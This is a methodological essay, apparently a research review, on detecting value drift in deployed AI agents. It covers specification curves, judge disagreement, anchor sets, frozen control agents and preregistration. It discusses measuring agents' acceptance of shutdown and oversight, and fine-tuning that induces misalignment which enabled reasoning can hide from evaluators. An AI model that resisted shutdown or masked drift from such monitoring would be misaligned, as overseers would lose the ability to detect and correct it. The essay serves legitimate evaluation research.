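The joint test measures how often that happens by creating data with no effect. For each question, the team flips a coin to decide whether to swap the two waves, moving everything it recorded for that question together. If the agent has not changed, it makes no difference which wave an answer came from, so the swapped data are as plausible as the real data. The team recomputes all 144 estimates, notes a summary such as the median change, and repeats the process with new coin flips. If 12 of 499 shuffled data sets have a median change at least as far from zero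 as the real one, then

p = (12 + 1) / (499 + 1) = 0.026.

Rohrer and colleagues note doubts about how to interpret a single p-value for the whole curve and whether the test's null hypothesis is sensible. In a drift study, that hypothesis is that the waves do not differ under any specification. Rejecting it shows that the waves differ under at least some specifications, but not which ones or why. If the agent's answers had become longer and all three judges penalised length, the test would reject the hypothesis even though the agent's values had not changed.

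### Experiments and surveys with language models

Vaccaro's catalogue lists 31 choices in seven groups: the agent, its software, the prompt, the experimental design, the processing of responses, the analysis and the reporting. Some of these choices hardly arise when a researcher asks a chat model single questions. With an agent, for example, the researcher can clear its memory between trials or keep it, decide which tools it gets, and send requests one at a time or in batches. The catalogue also includes the inference budget, which might allow more tokens or turns in one condition than in another.

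Vaccaro ran an experiment to show how much such freedom can change results. It tested anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just seen. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications. An anchoring index of 0 means no effect, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below 0, meaning estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0.

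A researcher could therefore have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring. Testing several models would not have prevented this. There are 84 ways to pick three models out of nine, and someone who picked after seeing the results could present three that agreed as a successful robustness check, creating what Vaccaro calls an illusion of robustness.

But the full range overstates the effect of arbitrary choices. Each specification used one model and one question, and the strength of anchoring may really differ between models and between questions. A distant anchor may also have a different effect from a near one. The extremes of the 2,430 estimates will also partly reflect chance. Vaccaro offers the experiment as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models anchor.

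In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh measured how much each choice contributed to the results. They had six models act as survey respondents on three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters. Their design had 2,592 cells and 600 specifications, and varied the model, the persona, the framing of the question, the style of the system prompt, the temperature and the number of worked examples.

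They report η² for each choice, which is the share of the variance in responses that the choice explains. On gun control, framing explained 16.0% and the model 6.5%, and no other choice explained more than the model. On the other two questions, the model explained the most. A team that tested only gun control would have concluded that framing deserved the most attention, which was not true for the other two questions. Even on gun control, the six choices taken separately explain less than half of the variance, so combinations of choices and chance must account for the rest.

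The direction of the partisan difference was much more stable. It was the same in 95% of specifications on two questions and 83% on the third, compared with a threshold of about 49% that Crainic and colleagues derived from shuffled data. The size of the difference was less trustworthy, since on the questions they considered well posed, the models' partisan gaps were 1.71 to 2.17 times as large as those in the real survey. A result can therefore appear in nearly every specification and still be wrong by a factor of two if the specifications share the same error.

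*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) also studied simulated respondents. Cummins had data from 85 people who completed two psychological scales, one measuring belief in a just world and the other a preference between racial groups. He asked models to predict each person's answers under 252 specifications, which varied the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the demographic details in the prompt, and whether the model received the questions together or separately.

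The two scales correlated at 0.26 among the real people. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, and GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 came closest to the human result, at 0.24. Changing only the temperature gave 0.17 at 0, 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5, with no steady trend that a researcher could have corrected for.

Some of this spread is noise, because 85 people are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. When Cummins repeatedly split the real participants into two halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, about as much as the simulated results differed from human ones (0.26). But noise is unlikely to explain all of the spread. With 85 respondents, a correlation near 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.10. Cummins could compute 232 estimates, which would span roughly 0.6 if they were independent estimates of the same value. They actually spanned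 nearly 1.2, and the range was just as wide among the 31 specifications with the temperature at zero, where random sampling from the model matters least.

In a second study, Cummins applied 66 specifications to a well-known demonstration by Argyle and colleagues that simulated respondents reproduce the associations among people's political and demographic answers. The original simulation matched the human pattern with a correlation of 0.72. Among the 53 specifications that gave enough usable output, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The other 13 failed because models refused to predict characteristics such as race or gender. Such failures bias a specification curve, and the bias is easy to miss because failed specifications don't appear on the plot.

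Finding the best specification and keeping it doesn't reliably solve the problem. Cummins chose the best specification on half of the participants and tested it on the other half. In the first study, its error in the correlation rose from 0.003 to 0.381. In the second, which had 500 participants, its match with the human pattern fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. Success also didn't transfer between tasks. GPT-3.5 with full demographic details and a temperature of 1.5 did best in the second study but was only at the 27th percentile in the first. Desai and colleagues similarly point out that trying several prompts can identify the best of an arbitrary set but can't show that it is better than the prompts nobody tried.

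Both survey studies asked models to imitate people, so the models' errors were errors in imitating them. These errors don't show how much an agent's own answers would vary on a topic such as shutdown.

### Wrong conclusions from labelled text

Drift studies depend on a judge's labels, and errors in those labels matter mainly if they lead to a wrong conclusion. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in social science, where researchers have language models label texts, for example as polite or hateful, and then use the labels to test hypotheses.

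The study compared each conclusion drawn from a model's labels with the one from a regression on ground-truth labels. The model's labels could produce a Type I error (finding an effect that isn't there), a Type II error (missing a real effect) or a Type S error (getting an effect's direction wrong). Messing cites the study as finding that 31% of conclusions were wrong overall, across 37 labelling tasks and 2,361 hypothesis tests.

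A much higher figure, 96.3%, is the share of hypotheses for which at least one combination of model and prompt led to a wrong conclusion. At least one combination led to the right conclusion for 98.9% of hypotheses, so a researcher who was free to choose could have reached either conclusion for nearly every hypothesis. With only the top models, a wrong conclusion was possible for 66.5% of hypotheses. Requiring a top model to reach the wrong conclusion under at least two prompts lowered this only to 56.7%, so a second prompt gives little protection against someone who is searching for a result.

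The 31% is the better guide to the risk for a researcher who picks a specification without looking at the results. A researcher who searched for a specification that gave the desired result could reach the 96.3%. Messing also reports that such a search could reverse the direction of 68% of statistically significant effects. The ground truth is also uncertain, because a regression on a finite sample of correctly labelled texts can miss a real effect. Baumann and colleagues re-estimated the risks to account for this.

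A drift study is a hypothesis test of the same kind, with the wave as the explanatory variable. Most drift studies lack the ground-truth labels that Baumann and colleagues used to identify wrong conclusions, so the same errors would go unnoticed.

### Which errors shrink with more questions

Vaccaro's and Cummins's curves show a total spread without separating its sources. Messing separates them with a statistical model in which every score is a sum of effects: one for the question, one for the prompt wording, one for the judge, one for each pairing of these, and noise. He calls each thing to be scored an item, which in a drift study would be a question with its answer. With N items, V prompt wordings, M judges and R repetitions at a fixed temperature, the variance of the average score is, leaving out two small temperature terms,

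σ²(item)/N + σ²(prompt)/V + σ²(item × prompt)/(NV) + σ²(item × judge)/(NM) + σ²(prompt × judge)/(VM) + σ²(noise)/(NVMR).

The item × judge term is large when judges disagree about particular answers, even if they agree on the overall rate. Every term with N in its denominator shrinks as a team adds questions, but the prompt and prompt × judge terms don't, so a team with one prompt and one judge keeps both at full size however many questions it asks. The formula leaves out the judges' overall leniency. Messing treats the choice of judge as a decision, not a random draw, so he recommends reporting how much the result depends on it.

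Researchers usually calculate the standard error as s/√N, where s is the standard deviation across items. Messing compared this estimate with a standard error from the full model in three tasks, each with 45 combinations of prompt, temperature and model. The last two columns show how often a 95% interval contained the average over all the combinations (for MMLU, the average for the model under test).

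| Task | Usual standard error too small by | Coverage, usual interval | Coverage, corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 57% | 93% | 93% |
| Safety verdicts | 43% | 80% | 93% |
| Ratings of political ideology | 41% | 49% | 93% |

If a standard error is 43% too small, a difference of 1.1 true standard errors looks like about 2, which is enough to call it significant. On MMLU, however, the usual intervals did no worse than corrected ones more than twice as wide. Messing attributes this to small prompt effects in two of the three models. The correction therefore seems to have been larger than most of those intervals needed, and the percentage in the first column doesn't measure how often the usual interval fails.

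Messing ran a simulation in which prompt, judge and temperature had effects of similar size. The usual 95% interval contained the true value 45% of the time with 20 items and 5% with 2,000. Messing enlarged some of these effects to make the problem visible, so the drop in coverage as items were added is more informative than the exact percentages.

In the safety task, three judges classified 141 answers under five prompt wordings and three temperatures, eight times each, for 50,760 verdicts at a cost of about $12. Disagreement between judges over particular answers made up 44% of the variance, while prompt wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. Doubling the number of answers would cut the variance of the average by 39%, while using one judge instead of three would roughly double that variance. Stronger judges didn't remove the disagreement. On a subset of the answers, it accounted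 for 61% of the variance when three frontier models were the judges, compared with 24% for the original three.

The small effect of wording that Messing found is hard to reconcile with Xinran Zhang's study, where rewording the judge prompt alone could change DeepSeek V3's harmful rate by 20 points. Messing's wordings were a language model's paraphrases of one instruction, and he describes his estimate of prompt sensitivity as a lower bound. His judges also found 94% of the answers safe, so there were few borderline cases where a new wording could change the verdict. Neither study shows how much wording would matter for answers about values, but Zhang's copyright cases seem the closer comparison because they were open to interpretation.

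Averaging over specifications can improve accuracy as well as precision. On 50 texts about political institutions, single specifications agreed with the majority of nine human raters 66% to 84% of the time, and 76% on average. The average over judges and temperatures agreed with the majority 80% of the time, more often than 73% of the single specifications did. Messing cautions that averaging can't remove a bias all the judges share.

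### When specifications measure different things

Messing left one task out of his table because its average meant so little. Three judges compared pairs of political answers. Claude Haiku chose answer A in 5% to 15% of its verdicts, GPT-4o in 22% to 34%, and Gemini in 55% to 71%. No confidence interval would make the overall average of 34% useful to a reader, because it combines what Messing calls "three incompatible answers".

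Rohrer and colleagues object in general to using a multiverse to answer a research question, because its specifications may have different estimands. An estimand is the exact quantity that an analysis is meant to estimate. If the estimands differ, there's no reason to expect the same answer from every specification, and the spread of the answers is a poor measure of how uncertain any one of them is. They cite Auspurg's reanalysis of a large multiverse in political science. Once she had fixed a clear estimand, many of the specifications were no longer justified, and those specifications had produced much of the variation.

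Poor specifications cause a different problem, because they can hide real drift or create false drift. In the earlier comparison of judge versions, the new Mistral judge gave 93% of proposals the same score. If it were one of the three judges in the shutdown study, a third of the specifications would show almost no drift, whatever the agent did. A reader might conclude that the other two judges had overstated the drift. Letter matching that misreads correct answers would instead record changes that never happened.

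The share of specifications that show drift depends on how many of each kind the researcher chose to include, so drift in two thirds of a curve does not mean a two-thirds chance of drift. If a team uses three judges from one company and one from another, the first company's judges produce three quarters of the curve. The choice of specifications is therefore itself a researcher degree of freedom. Rohrer and colleagues describe two groups that ran specification curves on the same data about teenagers' use of digital technology. One concluded that any link with well-being was small. The other disagreed with some of the first group's choices, looked specifically at girls and social media, and found a substantial negative link.

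The objection is weaker when a critic wants to show what other researchers might have reported. The critic can then include different estimands, as long as researchers might really have tried them. Vaccaro's anchoring curve serves this purpose well, even though it mixes models and questions. It would be a poor basis for estimating how strongly language models anchor, and she doesn't use it for that.

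For studies of values, the clearest case is the choice between forced and open answers. A forced choice between complying with a shutdown order and refusing it measures which way an agent leans when it has to pick. An open answer also allows it to ask a question, object and then comply, or propose a delay. Suppose the compliance rate falls by 6 points in the forced format and stays the same in the open one. Both results could be correct, because the agent may lean further toward refusal than before but still act the same way when it has other options. Pooling the two formats in one curve could give a median drop of 3 points, which would not describe the result in either format.

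To decide whether two options belong on the same curve, a researcher can imagine unlimited data and flawless grading and ask whether the two results should then agree. Two good paraphrases of a question should agree, but forced and open answers need not, and neither need a four-point scale and a five-point scale with a neutral option, like the scales that made GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities appear and vanish. When nobody knows whether the results should agree, Rohrer and colleagues report the advice of Del Giudice and Gangestad to run separate multiverses. They point out, though, that this makes more work for author and reader, and that a researcher could still decide which options are equivalent by looking at which grouping supports the preferred result.

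### A multiverse for drift

By this test, some of the 144 specifications for the shutdown question don't belong on the same curve. Moving the cutoff changes how severe an answer must be to count, and changing the refusal rule changes which answers the rate covers. The two cutoffs and two refusal rules therefore define four different quantities. The team should draw a separate curve for each quantity, with the 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 36 specifications that the remaining choices produce.

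Within each curve, it makes sense to vary the choices that shouldn't change the quantity being measured: the paraphrase, the layout, the order of the options, the judge and the wording of the judge prompt. Temperature is a doubtful case, because if the agent always runs at 0.7 in real use, its behavior at zero is a different quantity and doesn't belong in the same curve. For an agent with a memory, the team could also vary the layout of the stored notes, unless the agent's own software fixes it.

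The estimate for each specification should be the change between waves, with the same specification in both. Four invented specifications show why:

| Specification | First wave | Second wave | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 7% | +2 |
| B | 9% | 11% | +2 |
| C | 14% | 17% | +3 |
| D | 22% | 24% | +2 |

A curve of misalignment rates would run from 5% to 22% in the first wave and from 7% to 24% in the second. The change between waves is nearly the same under every specification, but the two curves overlap almost completely, so a reader could easily conclude that the results vary too much across specifications to show anything. Mismatched pairs, such as A in the first wave and D in the second, belong only in a critique of a study that switched specifications between waves.

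Kaplan's point about a judge's constant bias applies here to prompts as well, and Messing makes the same point about comparisons between models. What remains is the part of each effect that differs between waves, for instance because an update has changed how the agent responds to one layout. In a simplified version with one judge, the variance of the estimated change is

σ²(question)/N + σ²(format)/V,

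where σ(question) is now the standard deviation of the changes across questions, and σ(format) that of the changes across prompt formats. Suppose these are 20 points and 2 points. With 200 questions and one format, the standard error is √(400/200 + 4/1) ≈ 2.4 points. Asking 2,000 questions in the same format lowers it only to 2.0. Asking the original 200 in four formats lowers it to 1.7, with less than half as many answers. A standard error that ignored formats would be 0.4 points for the 2,000 questions, about a fifth of the right figure.

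Calculating σ(format) requires more than one format. It may be small, but taking differences doesn't guarantee that. In Zhang's data, the gap between DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 still varied by 22 points across judge prompts. Those are two different models, though, and an update will usually change an agent less.

Of the drift studies described earlier, the one by Fan and colleagues came closest to this design, with three prompt templates and stricter scoring. A full version for a deployed agent would need answers from both waves in every format, so the team has to choose its formats before the first wave. It can add judges later by regrading stored answers, but it can't ask the old agent questions in a new format once the provider has withdrawn that agent.

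## Controls that separate a changed agent from a changed measurement

Running many specifications shows how much a result depends on the researchers' choices, but not what a specification measures when nothing has changed or how small a change it can detect. A laboratory checks its scales for both by weighing one object twice and then weighing objects of known mass. Kaplan built his drift study around the same two checks, which he adapted from his earlier *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), a test of whether cheaper ways of running a model make its answers worse.

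### Testing the method on an unchanged model

Kaplan tested two open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase. He used 30 questions about self-interest (whether a model turns down resources or influence that its task doesn't need) and 30 about accepting human oversight. Each question had six paraphrases, for a total of 180 prompts per topic. He added 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, without paraphrases.

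To test his measurements against a known change, he created drift on purpose. He fine-tuned copies of each model on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice. He compared each copy with one trained only on correct advice, because any fine-tuning can change a model's behavior. Training on correct advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points. If he had compared the harmful-advice copies with the original model instead, he would have attributed that drop to the harmful advice.

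In the null test, each of 40 model configurations answered every prompt twice. On self-interest, the differences between the two samples averaged 0.6 points across configurations, although the two samples from a typical configuration were about 3 points apart. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of the 40 configurations, as expected by chance. It excluded zero for one configuration on oversight and none on harmful requests. A 3-point change between two single samples of this size would therefore not be unusual.

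The minimum detectable drift is the smallest change that a study has an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% level. It equals

(1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error,

where 1.96 is the threshold for significance and 0.84 is the extra margin needed to pass it 80% of the time. Kaplan's values, in percentage points, include these:

| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
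|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning, 75% harmful advice against none | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen without reasoning, 25% harmful advice against none | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama, correct advice against the original model | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

Across all of Kaplan's comparisons, the minimum detectable drift in self-interest ranged from about 3 to 11 points. It was lowest for Qwen with reasoning, which gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time and so varied little. Halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many questions. Detecting a 5-point drift in the noisier configurations would have taken 50 to 140 questions instead of the 30 Kaplan used.

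Kaplan also separated the sources of noise in the self-interest results. When the judge labelled 600 replies a second time, 98.5% of the labels stayed the same, and the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison. Most of the rest came from randomness in the models' replies. He concludes that adding questions improves precision more than using a better judge would.

That conclusion covers only random error. A study with a single judge cannot measure the disagreement between judges that Messing found. However, Kaplan's graded judge detected the same large shifts in self-interest.

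Researchers can also run a null test on the judge alone. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) gave judges pairs of programs that did the same thing, so the right verdict was a tie. In the main test, the judges called all 96 pairs ties. Even if the pairs were independent, this result would be compatible with an error rate of up to 3%, and the pairs came from only eight templates. In a further test on 32 items, showing Qwen3.8 a reference that it could not choose cut its accuracy on ties from 100% to 86% and raised its accuracy on real differences from 92% to 98%. A judge that passes a null test under one prompt may therefore fail under another, so researchers should run the test with the exact judge prompt that their study uses.

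### A fixed setting that hid real drift

Kaplan's most striking result concerns a setting that many teams would fix and forget. He tested the same fine-tuned copies of Qwen with reasoning on and off, and measured how many points less often they gave the aligned answer on self-interest than the copy trained on correct advice:

| Share of harmful advice in training | Fall with reasoning on | Fall with reasoning off |
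|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

With 75% harmful advice, the same weights gave the aligned answer 30 points less often when reasoning was off, but the fall was indistinguishable from zero when reasoning was on. For the result with reasoning on, Kaplan calculated an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval, of 2.9 points either way. By the usual standards, that result alone is a convincing finding of no drift.

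Readings of the model's internal activations support the larger figure. When 75% of the training advice was harmful, both the power-seeking reading and the behavior with reasoning off had moved 71% of the way to their values at 100%. However, these readings are not specific to harm, because training on correct advice moved the power-seeking reading by about twice the additional shift from harmful content.

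A small amount of reasoning hid most of the drift. In a separate run that capped reasoning length, the fall at 75% harmful advice shrank from 21 points with no reasoning to 5 points with a cap of 256 tokens, which the model usually reached before it finished reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with a string of dots also seemed to hide some of the drift, though Kaplan is less sure of this. Reasoning made every copy more aligned, which left less room for differences to show. This ceiling explains part of the effect, but it cannot account for a gap of nearly 30 points.

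Keeping the reasoning setting the same in both waves is still necessary. The original Qwen gave the aligned answer on self-interest 95.6% of the time with reasoning and 82.8% without, so a team that switched reasoning off between waves would measure a fall of about 13 points in an unchanged model. But testing only with reasoning on would miss a large change that could appear as soon as an operator switched it off. Kaplan recommends testing both ways and reporting the difference.

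How a team handles unfinished reasoning can also affect the measured drift. Kaplan's main experiments excluded attempts in which Qwen ran out of tokens, and even the copy trained on correct advice ran out at least once on 30% of the prompts. When he instead capped reasoning at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer from wherever it had got to, the 75% copy showed a detectable fall of 4.4 points. That copy's longest deliberations may have contained more of the drift, so excluding them may have hidden it.

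The study covers only two small models and has a single training run for most doses. Kaplan, the only author, checked the judge's labels by reviewing 20 replies himself and having an AI assistant review 60. He calculated the equivalence bounds after the experiments, whereas his earlier study fixed its bound in advance. The gap between reasoning on and off is far too large for these weaknesses to explain, but nobody yet knows whether larger models show it.

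### Telling a changed judge from a changed agent

Kaplan could keep the same judge throughout, but a team that monitors a deployed agent for months may rely on a judge that the provider updates without notice. A fall in scores could then come from a change in the agent or the judge. Li distinguishes these causes with an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers with fixed human labels.

His system runs two tests side by side. The main test checks whether the scores of new answers fall. For the anchor test, the judge re-scores a randomly chosen anchor after every fifth new answer, and the system tracks the gap between the judge's score and the human label. The agent has no influence on the anchors, so only a change in the judge can shift that gap. If the anchor test detects a shift, the system concludes that the judge changed. If the main test detects a fall, the system waits for a set number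 of further answers, called the guard window, and attributes the fall to the agent only if the anchor test still detects no shift.

Both tests have to remain valid however often the team looks at them. The rolling z-test does not, which is why it raised a false alarm on 75% of the unchanged streams of assistant replies. Li's tests work like a series of fair bets. The anchor test starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it, after each re-scored anchor, by

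1 + λ(q − g).

Here g is the gap between judge and human, rescaled from 0 to 1, and q is its average under the original judge. The bet size, λ, is set before the score arrives. If the judge hasn't changed, g averages q, so the multiplier averages 1 and the bet makes no profit on average. By Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, however long the betting continues. Li runs ten such bets for assistant replies, one in each direction for five rating criteria, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%.

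If the judge becomes harsher, g falls and the stake grows. Suppose q is 0.50, λ is 0.5 and the new judge produces a gap of 0.42 every time. Each anchor then multiplies the stake by 1.04, and the stake passes 100 after 118 anchors. At one anchor per five new answers, the alarm comes after about 590 answers, so even a good method takes time to detect a small change in the judge.

Li tested the system on simulated streams of 1,200 real answers, with 60 streams for each condition. In one test, the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 anchors, the system detected the change in all 60 streams of assistant replies and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. With 50 anchors, re-scored once per 20 answers, it detected the change in 4 of 60 streams of each type. It never attributed the change to the agent, but this is partly by design, because the main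 test detects only falling scores and a more lenient judge raises them.

A stricter judge prompt is a harder case because it lowers scores just as a worse agent would. With a guard window of 300 answers, the system attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 streams of assistant replies and in every stream of summaries. When nothing changed, it raised a false alarm in 2 of 60 streams. It detected real declines in the answers less reliably, finding 41 of 60 for assistant replies and 56 of 60 for summaries.

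With too few anchors, a change in the judge can be mistaken for a change in the agent. Li lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 without changing the quality of the assistant's replies. With 50 anchors, re-scored once per 20 answers, and a shorter guard window, the system wrongly attributed the drop to the replies in 48 of 60 streams. The main test detected the lower scores long before the anchor test had enough evidence, so its alarm looked like confirmation that the agent had got worse.

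A finding that the judge changed also doesn't rule out a change in the agent. In half of the 120 streams with the stricter prompt, the answers had actually become worse too, but Li's rule still attributes the change only to the judge. He intends that result as a signal to stop trusting the main test until the team has rechecked the judge.

The more serious gap for drift studies is that anchors cannot show how the judge reacts to a new style. If an agent starts to write longer answers and the judge scores them lower, the scores on the old anchors will stay the same, and the team would attribute the drop to the agent's values. To catch this, people have to label a sample of new answers in every wave. Li also recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time, because people's standards can change. His anchors were ratings of helpfulness and similar qualities, on which people may agree more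 readily than on whether an agent should question a shutdown order.

The betting-based test is useful when someone checks a dashboard every day and will act on the first alarm. Teams that measure in only two or three waves can instead re-score every anchor once per wave and compare each score with the earlier one.

### Crossed scoring and an unchanged control agent

An anchor set shows that a judge has changed. To find out how much of a measured drift the change explains, a team can have both judges grade the transcripts from both waves. In an invented example, an agent falls from 80% aligned under the old judge to 70% under the new one. The team had kept its transcripts and still has access to the old judge, so it fills in the other two cells:

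| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| First-wave transcripts | 80% | 73% |
| Second-wave transcripts | 77% | 70% |

The reported fall of 10 points, from 80% to 70%, compares opposite corners of the table, so it combines a change in the agent with a change of judge. Each column holds the judge fixed. The score falls from 80% to 77% under the old judge and from 73% to 70% under the new one, so the change in the agent accounts for 3 points. Each row holds the transcripts fixed, and in both rows switching to the new judge lowers the score by 7 points.

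The team also has a control agent, a copy whose model, memory and settings it froze at the first wave. The copy scored 80% then. In the second wave it answers all the questions afresh, the new judge grades it, and it scores 73%. Nothing about the copy has changed, so its fall measures everything else that did. Subtracting it gives

(70 − 80) − (73 − 80) = −10 + 7 = −3 points.

All three checks give 3 points, but they test different things. Crossed scoring uses stored transcripts, so it detects only changes in scoring. The control agent goes through the whole procedure again, so its score also reflects any change in the prompt format, the server or the simulated user's behavior. Kaplan's data show why a control agent is useful. The original Qwen scored 2.8 points lower on self-interest on a later server than on the first, almost the size of the real change in this example, and the 95% interval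 excluded zero. The difference fell to 0.3 points when he set aside replies that took no position, so it may have come from a few replies that were hard to classify.

Suppose the control agent had scored 69% instead of 73%. Its fall would then be 11 points, and the estimate for the real agent would be a rise of 1 point, although crossed scoring still shows a fall of 3. Something other than the judge, such as a reworded instruction, probably made both agents' answers look worse in the second wave. If instead the old judge had given the new transcripts 74%, the two columns would show different falls, of 6 and 3 points. Something in the new transcripts would be affecting one judge's scores but not the other's, and people would have to label a sample to determine which judge was right.

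Agreement between the three checks does not rule out chance, because they all depend on the same second-wave transcripts. With 1,000 independent answers per wave, the fall from 80% to 77% is about 1.6 standard errors. By Kaplan's formula, the team would need about 2,900 answers per wave for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size. The control agent adds noise, so the estimate that uses it has a standard error of about 2.7 points, compared with 1.8 for a single column. Comparing waves question by question would reduce both standard errors.

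The control works only if changes in measurement affect it as they affect the agent being studied. A frozen copy of that agent is the best choice, at least until the two differ substantially. If the provider doesn't allow one, the team can use an open model whose weights it has stored, but that model may respond differently to a new prompt. The control should also start from a score similar to the agent's, because a control that already gives aligned answers 99% of the time can barely score higher if the judge becomes more lenient.

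### Preregistering a drift study

These controls show what has changed, but they don't stop a team from running several versions of the study and reporting the one that found drift. Preregistration addresses that problem. The template that Vaccaro proposes for experiments with AI agents asks researchers to state the following before they collect any data:

- the exact model version, not just a name such as "GPT-4", with the sampling settings, token limits and date of access;
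- the full text of every prompt, word for word;
- the judge's version and its judge prompt, and what happens when judges disagree or refuse;
- the rules for excluding refused, filtered or unreadable answers;
- the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it;
- the history of pilot tests, including how many prompts and models the researchers tried first.

The pilot history is the least familiar item and perhaps the most useful. A researcher who tried 15 prompts before registering one has done nothing wrong, but may have kept the prompt that happened to produce the expected pattern. In a drift study, this risk is greatest when the team can already see how the later version of the agent behaves. If the team tries 15 prompts on both versions and registers the one with the largest difference, the study will look like a test of a prediction even though the team chose the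 prompt for the difference it had already shown.

The template also covers studies that run many specifications. Researchers list every specification beforehand and report them all afterwards, so they can't leave inconvenient ones out of the specification curve.

A team studying drift should also register the dates of the waves, the smallest change it would consider important, the control agent, and what it will do if a provider withdraws the agent or the judge. It should specify which result counts as drift, for example a fall under both judges that is larger than the fall in the control agent.

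Preregistration has no effect on specification bias. If the provider updates the judge during the study, a team that follows its registered plan will report false drift, even without p-hacking. The plan has to include the anchors and the control agent.

### Testing on a model that does not exist yet

Preregistration ordinarily works because the data don't exist yet. A released language model is available at any time, so a researcher can run the whole study in private and register it afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers develop the analysis on current models, register it along with precise rules for which future models are eligible, and run the confirmatory test on the first eligible model released afterwards. They can't tune the prompt to that model because it isn't available when they register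 the analysis.

They tried this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In the first, models judged whether a person or an AI wrote each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots that could write one were widely available. In the second, models chose which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, when the later day had fewer about half the time. The researchers ran 11 prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a false effect if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the later day at least 53% of the time.

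When the same configuration ran on the next model, 17 of 23 false effects (73.9%) disappeared on the reviews and 32 of 44 (72.7%) disappeared on the diaries. The researchers also registered their own study and waited for the next release, Grok 4.20. Six of the seven configurations that had produced a false effect on the previous model did not produce one on Grok 4.20.

The baseline for these percentages is the rate across all valid results, whether or not the previous model had shown a false effect. For the diaries, only 44 of the 184 valid results reached 53%, so about 76% fell short. On this task, moving to the next model seems to have removed the advantage of picking a favourable configuration, which is what the method should do. It did not reduce false effects below their ordinary rate, and with 100 diaries a result can easily reach 53% by chance. On the reviews, 26% of the false effects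 carried over, while only about 12% of all valid results were false effects, so some of the advantage remained.

The method is poorly suited to following one agent over time. Suppose an agent has worked for six months and now seems to accept fewer shutdown orders. The next model released is a different agent, with no first wave for comparison and none of the first agent's memories, so its responses to shutdown orders can't show whether the first agent drifted. Copying the memories across would not solve this. In the trading simulation that Menon and colleagues used, different models responded very differently to the same inherited record.

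In a longitudinal study, the second wave of data doesn't exist yet. If the team registers its plan before that wave and runs the wave only once, it gets much the same protection without changing agents.

The idea of Thomas and colleagues would work better for the judge. A team could register that the first eligible judge released after the second wave will regrade the transcripts from both waves. Nobody could have tuned the judge prompt to that judge, and the agent under study would stay the same. The plan would need a rule for rejecting a bad judge, since an upgraded model can give nearly every answer the same score. The template from Thomas and colleagues already skips a model that gives too many invalid outputs and moves to the next one. A drift study could also require a minimum level of agreement with the human labels on an anchor set.

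### Testing several values at once

Vaccaro's catalogue includes testing many measures and reporting the best one. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With seven value dimensions, each p-value would have to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6 and so on, and stops at the first failure. If the smallest three p-values were 0.004, 0.008 and 0.03, only the first would be significant under Bonferroni's correction, but the first two would be significant under Holm's.

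Lowering the significance threshold to 0.007 to correct for multiple comparisons raises the minimum detectable drift from 2.8 to about 3.5 standard errors, so a study needs roughly 60% more questions to detect the same change in any one dimension. Averaging the dimensions into one score would avoid the correction but can hide drift in a single dimension. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, even though self-interest fell by 18 points. A team that expects a particular dimension to change can register it as the main outcome and treat the others as exploratory.

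### Cost, retired models and lost flexibility

Vaccaro reports an argument by Horton and colleagues that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. She replies that researchers need preregistration most in this case, because expense no longer limits how many versions they try. She compares such experiments with reviews of published studies, which are also inexpensive to redo and which researchers now routinely register.

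The controls also cost money, but regrading short answers is cheap. In Li's study, a call to the expensive judge cost about $0.0016. At that price, having a second judge regrade 1,000 short answers from each of two waves would cost about $3. Agent transcripts are often much longer, so regrading them would cost more. Li's full monitoring system cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score every answer, and a version that cost 21% as much missed most of the real declines. Human labels are probably the largest expense, and a team that can't afford many should use them on new answers that the two judges score differently.

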